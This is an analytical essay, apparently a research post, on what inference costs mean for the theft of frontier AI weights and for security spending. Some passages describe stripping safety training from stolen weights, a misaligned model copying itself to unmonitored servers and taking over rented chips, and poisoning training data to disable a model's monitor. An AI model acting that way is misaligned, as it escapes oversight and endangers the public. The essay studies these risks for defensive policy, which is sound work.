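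The agencies accused the six of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. They called distillation in general "a legitimate and useful technique", but said it was the core of model development for these companies. They said Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They wrote that the companies had saved time and money, but did not estimate how much. They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

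Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

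The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. The main omission was probably what American companies had spent to train the models that produced the data. That was far more than the price of the data itself, since even 10 billion tokens at $50 per million would have cost only $500,000. A distiller, like a thief, gets some benefit from the spending on training without paying for it.

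China rejected the accusations the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said they had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It called distillation a neutral method developers everywhere use, and said American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models extensively. It accused Washington of trying to protect a monopoly and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Chan (2026) quoted the foreign ministry's Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

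CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the commerce ministry had already denied American accusations about Kimi K3 in July, while also defending the practice. The denial and the defence are compatible, but the defence does not address the agencies' complaint about terms of use. By publishing their weights, many Chinese developers invite others to learn from their models in a way that Anthropic and OpenAI do not.

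Distilling a model through paid access is an imperfect substitute for stealing its weights. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek estimated in its technical report on V4 that the model was about three to six months behind the leading models. Lawfare also cites a Chinese blogger's report that shortages of computing power and cash had kept V4 limited to text. Unlike a thief, a distiller still has to train a model, which could matter a good deal to a state that is short of chips. A criminal group could not train a competitive model from purchased answers, but it can download one that a company such as DeepSeek has published.

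Distillation could also become a worse substitute for stealing weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised American developers to detect suspicious use, share information about it, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. If such measures work, they make the weights more attractive to steal, because a model on the thief's own machines gives unaltered answers.

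Outsiders also cannot buy answers from a model that its developer keeps in-house. In the Forethought essay, Ord warned that a company using inference during training might greatly improve its best model without outsiders knowing. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model stronger than any it sold at the time. A rival that wanted that model's abilities would have had to develop them independently, wait for a release, or steal the weights.

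## Who could run a stolen frontier model by late 2026

A thief would need computers with enough memory to hold the model. In 2024, Nevo called the computing power needed to run a stolen model negligible, because each token cost so little. By late 2026, several developers had published open-weight models with a trillion or more weights, and users had worked out what it takes to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size of their best models, so these open models are the nearest stand-in for a stolen one.

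### A terabyte of fast memory

Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. The model has 1.05 trillion weights, and the standard version stores each in one byte:

memory for the weights = 1.05 trillion × 1 byte ≈ 1.05 terabytes

All of this has to sit in the fast memory attached to the AI chips before the model can produce its first token. Mistral Large 4 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. According to Mistral, 49 billion weights are in use at any moment, less than 5% of the total. The design reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed, because the next token may use any of the groups. The chips also need memory for the intermediate results the model stores for each request.

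Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) compares hardware that can run the model. One server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2.1 terabytes of memory and can run the standard version. Eight of the older H200 chips have barely enough memory to hold the weights, so the published instructions use 16. Mistral offers a compressed version of 610 gigabytes and reports no loss of accuracy on its own list of tests. Outside developers have compressed the weights to 233 gigabytes, though rounding them that heavily usually makes a model worse.

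A B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A server with eight of them costs about $87 an hour, or $63,000 a month. Training takes far more chip time. Mistral used 4,000 chips for roughly two months, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). That would cost about $56 million at the $9.52 an hour that EconoTimes gives for the similar B200. The same chip time could keep one copy of a model running on eight chips for 83 years.

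A thief who rents a server pays less per token when it processes hundreds of questions together than when it processes one at a time, because the rent is the same either way.

| Tokens per second from one server | Cost per million tokens at $87 an hour |
|---|---|
| 50 (one answer at a time, an assumed speed) | $482 |
| 1,000 | $24 |
| 4,800 | $5 (RAND's 2024 estimate) |
| 11,500 | $2.10 (Mistral's price to customers) |

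Digital Matters put the last break-even point higher, at 17,000 tokens per second, which implies a rent of about $129 an hour. Mistral's price of $2.09 may be a temporary discount, since its documentation shows it beside a price of $4.18.

RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens is therefore realistic only for a thief with a steady stream of work. Someone with a single question could pay about a hundred times as much per token, but wouldn't need many tokens. An answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning would occupy the server for 17 minutes and cost $24, compared with 25 cents at RAND's price.

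A leading closed model may be larger than Mistral Large 4. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up about 1.4 terabytes. The recommended setup has at least 64 chips, which cost more than 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) to buy, according to the pseudonymous Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. The weights alone would fit on eight B300s, so the recommended setup is presumably meant for a service with many users. A model with ten trillion weights at one byte each would need five or six B300 servers, which would cost about $430 to $520 an hour.

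Unlike Mistral's users, a thief would have no published setup instructions. Chips were also scarce. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a comparison of companies that rent out AI chips, reported that supply "has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026).

### How prices have moved since o3

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, or 47% a quarter. The report tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In one example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on the GPQA Diamond science questions in January 2025 at about 30 cents per question. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts this decline at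 about 725-fold in under 18 months.

That example is not typical, since 725-fold in 18 months is about 80-fold a year. The earlier model was probably not the full o3, because *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives its release date as 31 January 2025, the day OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini.

Other ways of measuring give very different results. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and calculated the trend in three ways:

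- The price of the same model, followed over time, fell by about 10% a year.
- The price adjusted for the quality of the models on sale roughly halved each year.
- The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens faster than each token got cheaper.

Zhu's figure is much smaller than Roodman's, at least partly because Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. Zhu's figure is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out tests whose questions may have been in models' training data changed the annual rate by about two-thirds.

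The first figure is the most relevant to a thief, because a stolen model is fixed and gains nothing from newer, more efficient ones. In January 2025, people who thought high costs would price thieves out worried that a $3,000 task would cost only $3 after three years. With the same weights, the task would cost about $2,200 if costs fell 10% a year. It would cost about $900 if costs fell in line with chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates is growing 49% a year. Better software could lower the cost further, but a thousandfold drop in three years looks very unlikely for an unchanged model.

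*The Price of Progress* found that the price of running frontier models on standard tests was rising three- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Running the best current model at full strength therefore costs a thief more with each generation, though last year's performance is probably available cheaply without stealing anything.

### Small groups and resellers

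Whether these costs stop a thief depends on the thief's motive. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee lists the possible motives and gives reasons to doubt some of them. The table shows the cost of four kinds of use at $86.80 per server-hour for a model the size of Mistral Large 4. The server counts are assumptions.

| Use | Servers | Time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group that wants 20 long answers | 1 | A week, mostly for setting up | $15,000 |
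| One copy that runs without a break | 1 | A year | $760,000 |
| A lagging developer's research agents | 100 | A year | $76 million |
| A state that uses 20,000 chips | 2,500 | A year | $1.9 billion |

In October 2025, Ord added the case of a small group with a few harmful questions. Once the model was working, 20 answers of 50,000 tokens each would take less than six hours and cost about $480, even if generated one at a time. Most of the $15,000 for the week would go toward getting the model working. An amateur with $1,000 would have about $520 left after paying for the answers, enough for roughly six hours of setup. If the stolen model were six times as large, the week would cost nearly $90,000, which is still within Nevo's $1 million budget for a criminal syndicate or well-funded terrorist group.

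According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), developers, in reports on their models, and government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern. This concern is about what AI might help someone do, whether or not the model was stolen. Banerjee considers it very unlikely that weakly resourced groups could steal frontier weights, and worries more about states. A small group would more plausibly get the weights after someone else had leaked them.

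A criminal or commercial reseller has a harder problem. Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has fewer chips than OpenAI and can't spread its costs over as many customers. The figures for Mistral Large 4 support this where the legal seller charges $2.10 per million tokens. At that price, the reseller would have to sell 11,500 tokens per second around the clock to pay the rent.

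A reseller could cover its costs more easily at frontier prices. At the $50 per million tokens that Willison used for GPT-6 Astra, it would need to sell about 480 tokens per second to cover the cost of one server, or about 2,900 to cover six. High running costs alone would therefore not protect a developer that charges much more than an open-weight service. But the stolen model would soon be overpriced, because the developer could cut its price or release a better model, and Tabarrok notes that new leading models also deliver older levels of performance more cheaply.

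A stolen model would also be hard to sell openly. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspicious service to check whether it runs a stolen copy. The operator could still sell secretly to customers who will pay extra for a model that refuses nothing, but there may be too few of them to keep a server busy.

A thief needs hardly any inference to sell the stolen weights. Banerjee thinks another country might pay $100 million or more for them, but doubts they would be worth that much if free models were only a couple of months behind. The buyer then has to pay to run the model, so the question becomes what a state could do with the weights.

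### States and chip controls

A state might want thousands of copies for hacking, surveillance, military planning or its wider economy. Heim estimated in 2024 that a training run took around 20,000 chips. Renting that many B300s for a year would cost $1.9 billion, nearly twice Nevo's figure for a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Such a state can find the money if the work matters enough, but it may not be able to get the chips.

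Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies to have licences for advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to overseas chips entirely.

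Such a rule has two opposing effects on a thief. It leaves fewer chips for running a stolen model, as Schneider and Heim implied in their 2024 discussion of export controls. But it also slows training, so stealing a finished model saves more time. If the rule would delay Moonshot's next release by six months, a rival's stolen weights would let it avoid that delay and use its remaining chips to run the model.

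Moonshot has found it hard to run K3. It stopped taking new consumer subscriptions in July 2026 because it was short of computing power, according to a headline in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Moonshot had trained K3 itself and knew how to run it, so its shortage suggests that a Chinese organisation with stolen weights would also struggle to offer the model to the general public.

Chip controls are less effective at preventing narrower uses. Moonshot tested K3 on chips from other suppliers as well as Nvidia's, according to Yicai's report *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026). Some Nvidia chips also arrive illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At roughly $38,000 each, the price implied by the hardware estimate for K3, that would be nearly 80,000 chips, or almost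 10,000 eight-chip servers. A hacking unit that needs a few hundred copies of a model could probably get enough chips to run them, even if its government could not supply a whole economy.

### Lagging developers

A developer that has fallen behind might steal a better model to do its AI research. Banerjee sees decent value in this if the model's developer uses it internally but has not yet released it. He imagines a lagging country stealing a future OpenAI model that makes research five times as fast, and getting the same speed-up.

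The best evidence for such a benefit comes from METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic gave access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could also help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

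Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, and AI help doubles the leader's speed but not the follower's. After six months, the leader has made 12 months of progress at the old pace and the follower has made six, so the gap has grown to 12 months. If the follower had stolen the leader's model and got the same help from it, the gap would still be six months, or less if the follower also trained its own model on the stolen model's answers (distillation).

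However, the follower might not get the same help. METR's estimate is for a company with its own staff, chips, software and research methods. Banerjee points out that weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how its developer trained it, unless the training data included internal documents. The follower would also have to divide its chips between running the stolen model and testing the ideas it produced.

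Even so, running costs would be a weak deterrent. Running 100 copies for a year on one server each would cost $76 million, which a company or state that already trains large models could afford. If each copy needed six servers, the cost would rise to about $460 million, and the developer might choose to run fewer. It already pays for research staff and experiments, so it can judge the stolen model by how much more progress each chip produces. Inference scaling may strengthen this motive more than any other on Banerjee's list, because longer thinking makes the model more useful for research and gives the thief a reason to pay for it.

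### Leaks and models that copy themselves

Someone who leaks weights out of a belief in open access doesn't have to pay to run them, because the people who download them bear that cost. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to leak weights, since publicly revealing the theft of an American company's best model would harm their diplomatic relations, but a group of activists might.

File size would limit a leak's reach more than it did with LLaMA. The smallest LLaMA model had 7 billion weights, or 7 gigabytes at one byte each, and could run on a good home computer. Even the most compressed version of Mistral Large 4 is more than 30 times that size. Most businesses that host open-weight models would also be reluctant to host a stolen one, so downloaders would need their own servers instead of simply renting access at $2.10 per million tokens.

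But far more people could still run it than could steal it. Thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups can afford $87 an hour. A leak would spare the small group in the first row of the table the most difficult and expensive step, so it could add to the risk of catastrophic misuse even though few people could run the model at home.

The last possibility on Banerjee's list is that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, copies its own weights to machines where nobody monitors it. A copy that isn't running can do nothing, so this case depends on inference more directly than the others. A server to run one copy continuously would cost about $2,100 a day, and the model would have to earn that money, steal it or take over somebody else's chips.

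Nanos, Harshe and Kruse quote a September 2026 post in which OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that companies renting out AI chips have limited cybersecurity, and that rogue agents would try to take one over "to run more copies". The victim would then pay for the chips, so their price would not stop the model. The shortage of chips might stop it, because few would be idle and paying customers would notice if theirs stopped working. How long a model could hide inside a large data centre is uncertain, and depends on the security of companies that never had its weights.

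### What free models leave for a thief to gain

Most of these attackers could download an open-weight model instead of stealing one. Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, stolen frontier weights add little. DeepSeek put its own V4 about three to six months behind the leading models. When Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, the model ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, and the company placed it slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its technical report, as 吕 reported.

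The gap is much wider on some harder tests. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes to software by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Mistral reports 19.7% for Mistral Large 4, the best result among the open models it compared, and 17.3% for Kimi K3. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2. Mistral also published a blind comparison in which human graders preferred its model's code to that of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most coding, only 22% of the time.

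A thief who wants the best available AI programmer or researcher would therefore gain a lot from a frontier model, at least for a while. But the advantage shrinks as free models improve, so there is less reason to steal weights now and wait for them to become cheap to run. If free models catch up within a year, the cost of running the stolen model will have fallen by perhaps 10% to a third, and the thief could then download an equally capable model that may also be cheaper to run.

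That holds only if free models catch up at the task. Some depend on distillation from American models, which American developers are trying to stop, and Moonshot may release models less often if it loses its overseas chips. If free models fall further behind, stolen weights stay valuable for longer.

### Abilities that customers cannot buy

Stolen weights may be able to do more than the product on sale, so an open-weight model that matches the product may not match the weights. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it said they were the same underlying model. Anyone can buy access to Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access to Mythos.

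A thief who had the weights would not need to apply to Anthropic for approval. Some safeguards are separate programs that check questions and answers on the developer's machines, so they do not come with the weights. Others are trained into the model, and Banerjee expects attackers to remove them with further training, as people did with LLaMA. The stolen model would then help with tasks that Anthropic refuses to ordinary customers and may refuse even to approved ones.

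A customer of Fable 5.2 who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may get no useful answer at any price. Better safeguards on the public model reduce misuse by customers, but they also give malicious people more reason to want the weights rather than paid access.

The same is true of the comparison with free models, but to a lesser extent. Mistral says Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, but someone with the weights can train those refusals away too. Once the refusals are removed from both the stolen model and the free one, the thief gains only the difference in underlying ability. Outsiders can't fully measure that difference in cybersecurity and biology by testing Fable 5.2, because its safeguards are designed to hold back the abilities they would need to test.

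## What each view implied for spending on weight security

By late 2026, a small group could afford to run a stolen model to answer a few hard questions, while a state that wanted to run one for its whole economy might not have enough chips. Developers and governments could spend money on keeping the weights from such groups and states, or on other measures against them. Inference scaling matters to that choice only if it changes which spending prevents the most harm.

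### Where the next dollar would go

If the cost of computing power limits what thieves can do with stolen weights, additional security spending should go to keeping chips away from hostile users. It could also go to protecting secret methods for training and running models efficiently, because a rival with better methods needs fewer chips. Policing paid access matters too, since a customer can buy the same long reasoning without stealing the weights.

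If long thinking makes stolen weights more capable, the money should go to guarding them before they are stolen, because nobody can take back a stolen file. By contrast, a government that loosens chip controls by mistake can tighten them again, and a company can cut off a customer. RAND thought in 2024 that the defences for SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, might take around five years to build. A company that waited for proof that theft had become dangerous would start this work late, while the same weights kept getting cheaper to run.

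Different people control parts of these budgets. Governments enforce export controls, so a developer that decides its weights matter less can't move the money to chip controls. It can spend more on monitoring its customers, and Anthropic's record suggests that this needed work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own document, describes two failures. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. And for nearly a year, some 50,000 people working for such firms used Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology questions, so any of them who wanted forbidden answers would not have needed to steal a model to get them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic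 found no evidence of concerning misuse in the transcripts it had kept, and nobody took any weights in the April incident.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as developers check customers more strictly and make their models' answers less useful for distillation. These measures make it harder to get answers without safeguards through ordinary access, so theft becomes more attractive by comparison. Chip controls have a similar effect because they slow a rival's own training, so a stolen model saves more time. If a developer also keeps its methods secret, the weights may be the only shortcut left. So even someone who expects running costs to limit misuse has reason to spend more on protecting the weights as the other measures start to work.

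### How much protection a file needs

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Miles Brundage suggested aiming to make a model much more expensive to steal than to recreate. This goal can be combined with Nevo's budgets for different attackers, under which SL4 should defeat most state operations costing up to $10 million and SL5 should defeat most costing up to $1 billion.

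In Ord's February 2025 scenario, where training compute levels off, a new model costs about $78 million to train. SL4 would not stop a theft operation costing more than $10 million, so a state that could train its own model would still save money by stealing one. The cost of training an equivalent model falls fourfold a year in this scenario, dropping below $10 million after about 18 months. From then on, SL4 would be enough to make training cheaper than theft. If the cost of training frontier models instead keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a new model costs about $960 million two years later, and only SL5 comes close to making theft more expensive than training.

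Nevo's budgets are rough, but the comparison suggests that Ord's scenario does not justify stopping at SL3. It mainly shortens the time a particular file needs stronger protection. Running costs affect only whether the model is worth having, not this result, because a thief who trained an equivalent model instead would also have to pay them.

Whether inference scaling made a stolen model more or less dangerous depends on what the thief wants to do with it. The table uses the rental prices and chip counts for a model the size of Mistral Large 4.

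| Thief | Level that should stop the theft | Effect of inference scaling on the case for that level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group with a few harmful questions | SL3 | Raises it | The weights can answer harder questions, and the group can afford the rent |
| Criminal reseller | SL3 | Lowers it | The reseller pays for every token and competes with the developer |
| State hacking unit that wants a few hundred copies | SL4 | Raises it | Each copy can do harder work, and the unit can probably find the chips |
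| Lagging developer with a state's help | SL4 or SL5 | Raises it | Long thinking makes the model more useful for research |
| State that wants to supply its whole economy | SL5 | Could do either | Running the model takes more chips, but theft frees those needed for training |

A company cannot choose a separate security level for each of these thieves. If it needs SL3 to stop the small group, it is also protected from the reseller, so the fall in resale profits doesn't let it spend less. Inference scaling would therefore lower the target level only if it weakened the reason to guard against each serious attacker at that level. That might happen at SL5 if states wanted stolen models only for mass use and had too few chips for it, but a state that wants faster AI research still has a strong motive to steal them.

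The first row is the least certain. If such a group could get the weights only after someone else leaked them, SL3 would not be enough, because the developer would also have to stop whoever stole and leaked them.

### The dispute over whether strong security is worth trying

Most of the argument about priorities had little to do with inference scaling, and some of it came earlier. In February 2024, seven months before o1, Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research gave a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, and thought they needed SL5 because the most capable states were likely to make them a priority target.

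Ladish had worked on security at Anthropic, where in 2022 the whole team was two people working part-time. It had grown to a few dozen by the time of the talk, but he still doubted that companies would go beyond SL3, or perhaps SL4, for commercial reasons. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said this estimate was not well calibrated. A company that spent this much on its own would fall behind competitors that didn't, so he wanted governments to share the work.

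Ladish's case for spending on weight security did not depend on inference scaling. Palisade had removed the safety training from Llama 2, one of Meta's open-weight models, for a few hundred dollars, and he expected thieves to do the same with far more capable models. He also thought that plans for keeping advanced AI under control relied on careful developers, and that people willing to steal a model were unlikely to be careful with it.

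Brundage was answering people he half-jokingly called "security doomers". They believe that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state hackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He conceded that a measure that halved the speed of a leading company's research would be untenable, because no such company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He also expected most algorithmic secrets to leak, since an employee can remember one and explain it in a sentence or two.

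Brundage thought weights were a better target for security spending because they are huge and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. Writing out a trillion weights by hand, at one a second, would take about 32,000 years, though Brundage put it at hundreds of thousands. He imagined a data centre where several people have to approve any transfer of weights, and where equipment at both ends of each cable lets through only permitted kinds of data. He cited the private keys that underpin secure websites as evidence that organisations can guard a valuable secret while billions of people use services that depend on it. He wanted governments and companies to share the cost of developing such defences.

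Brundage's position puts protecting weights ahead of protecting algorithmic secrets, whereas the view that high running costs make stolen weights less dangerous would favour the secrets. But Brundage was mostly comparing how hard the two are to protect, while Ord considered how much the weights are worth to a thief. Someone could agree with both and still spend the next dollar on weights, because protecting a slightly less valuable file may be far easier than stopping ideas from spreading. Brundage mentioned longer thinking as one way of getting better answers from weights, and noted that most AI chips run models instead of training them. His argument doesn't depend on either point and would also apply to a model that answers at once.

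Others in AI safety worried in 2025 that strong security would hinder safety research, much of which consists of experiments on the newest models. Strict controls would limit who could run those experiments and how often. They also pointed out that an attacker may not need the weights to cause a catastrophe. A data centre that limits outgoing data to meet SL5 still has to take in training data. Someone who corrupted that data could disable the system that monitors a powerful model, or turn the model against its developer. Inference scaling would not hinder this attacker, because the developer pays to run the sabotaged model.

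The same people thought partial security was worth having, even if the best state hackers could still get through. States that steal a model have their own reasons to keep it from terrorists, so stopping weaker attackers may reduce the number of parties that hold it. High running costs can also reduce the number of parties able to use it. Spending on security against a poor thief achieves less to the extent that the thief could not have afforded to run the model anyway. Running costs do little to stop a thief who wants only 20 answers, so security against that thief keeps most of its value.

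### Whether weak security discourages a race

Some people in AI safety doubted that strong security was desirable at all. In an online exchange, one side argued that rival countries might race harder if they could not see each other's models. If each thinks there is a 30% chance that it is far behind, each invests more, sees the other do the same, and invests again. If they could steal each other's best models, each would know whether it was behind, and would gain little by sprinting, because the other would soon catch up.

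That argument concerns information, and would apply even if models cost nothing to run. The same side also argued, from running costs alone, that a smaller group with a stolen model would not be very dangerous, because doing serious harm with it would take hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. The proponent of this argument admitted to being confused about how much dangerous inference would cost. The reply was that someone who wanted the design of a biological weapon would need very little inference to get it, and would not need the model afterwards. Ord made much the same point in October 2025. Prices in late 2026 support the point about compute, but they do not show that the model's answers would be good enough.

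Defenders of spending on weight security described a hypothetical race between a leading company and a rival with a fifth of its computing power. The leader has a model that can automate 90% of AI research, and would need another eight months at full speed to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The rival would need 40 months if it started from the same model. Neither side can be sure of these times, and the leader thinks the rival might need as little as five months.

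If the rival has stolen the model, the leader can rely on only five months, less time than it needs itself, so it has a strong reason to rush. If the rival must first spend at least 12 months building a similar model, the leader can rely on 17 months. It could then put more than half of its computing power into safety work and would have longer to negotiate.

High running costs weaken this case but don't eliminate it. If automated research requires long thinking, the rival can run far fewer copies of the stolen model, and five months becomes less likely. But the leader's decision to rush depends on what it fears the rival could do, and the leader may not know how many chips the rival has or how efficiently it uses them. The other side had cited nuclear weapons to show that knowing a rival's strength can calm a race. That comparison is limited, because inspecting a rival's warheads doesn't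 give the inspector any, whereas a thief can use a stolen model to help build the next one.

One proposed compromise was to let rivals try each other's models through an API while keeping the weights secure. But rivals could not be certain that the API served the developer's best model. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave this objection some support. It disclosed an internal model, known only as Model 2, that was more capable than anything the company sold at the time and that the company did not intend to release.

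### Anthropic's security targets

Anthropic sets its security targets through its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a separate scale from RAND's, with safeguards at each level for models that reach certain abilities. Anthropic (2026) lists changes to the policy, including one that narrowed the protection promised for weights. On 14 May 2025, the company removed all sophisticated insiders, and insiders working under a state's control, from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state.

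The change came three months after Ord argued that weights were becoming less valuable to secure, but Anthropic's list describes it as a minor revision and does not connect it to his argument. Later that month, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but could not rule this out because the model did much better than its predecessor on key tests. Anthropic therefore strengthened security because of the model's ability, not the cost of running a stolen copy.

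None of the changes listed up to May 2026 raises or lowers a security target because of inference costs. Other developers, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set their own targets and may have raised or lowered them for that reason.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 after concluding that it might be unable to meet the requirements for its higher safety levels on its own. RAND had found that robust protection against states was not yet possible and would need help from national security agencies. The new version requires regular risk reports and a published plan for safety work. By April, Anthropic had started what it called moonshot research projects. The security projects are meant to find unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers (Zvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic plans to complete them by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research.

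That timing makes sense given what a lagging developer could do with such a model. Anthropic tests how often its models find the root cause of real technical problems from its past, leaving out those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. A rival can't rent Model 2 or train on its answers, so theft would be the quickest way to get it. Yet Zvi describes Anthropic's weight security as "still stuck at ASL-3".

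According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it designed the ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The scope excluded sophisticated insiders and state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. It listed ten protective measures, including limits on how much data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. The public version of the report withholds caveats about six of the ten measures and does not identify which six.

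Anthropic also gave reasons to expect that securing weights would get harder. Attackers' motivation and skill were growing faster than defences could improve, and the company was spreading its work over new data centres whose operators were not equally good at security. Inference scaling probably makes the data centre problem worse. If each answer takes more computing, a developer needs more chips to serve the same customers, and may have to keep copies of the weights in more places. Longer thinking can therefore make a given level of security more expensive for the developer, which is left out of the view that running costs offer protection because that view is based only on the thief's costs.

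Anthropic came closest to the dispute over inference scaling when it remarked that the incentive to steal weights was growing. It expected theft to become more attractive as it became harder to get answers without safeguards through legitimate access. Ord's argument was about the cost of running a model after stealing it. Both can be true of the same model, because theft looks better to someone Anthropic has refused as a customer and worse to someone who hoped to run a cheap rival service.

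### The assessments of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who had studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

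Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Anthropic's objection is fair, because outsiders can easily miss both defences and weaknesses that a company keeps secret. But its own August report placed some sophisticated state attacks out of scope, which is consistent with a rating well short of SL5. The dispute is more about whether Anthropic fully meets SL3 than about whether it could withstand a determined state.

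Ladish had guessed at a level between SL2 and SL3 almost three years earlier. His guess and the 2026 assessments used different evidence, so comparing them doesn't give a precise measure of progress, but nothing in them suggests that either company had reached SL4 by 2026. RAND estimated that reaching SL5 would take around five years, which, counting from 2024, means about 2029 even if the work had started immediately.

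Rosen recommended isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Companies hesitate because all of these measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen wanted the government to help by providing specialist staff and classified information about threats. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

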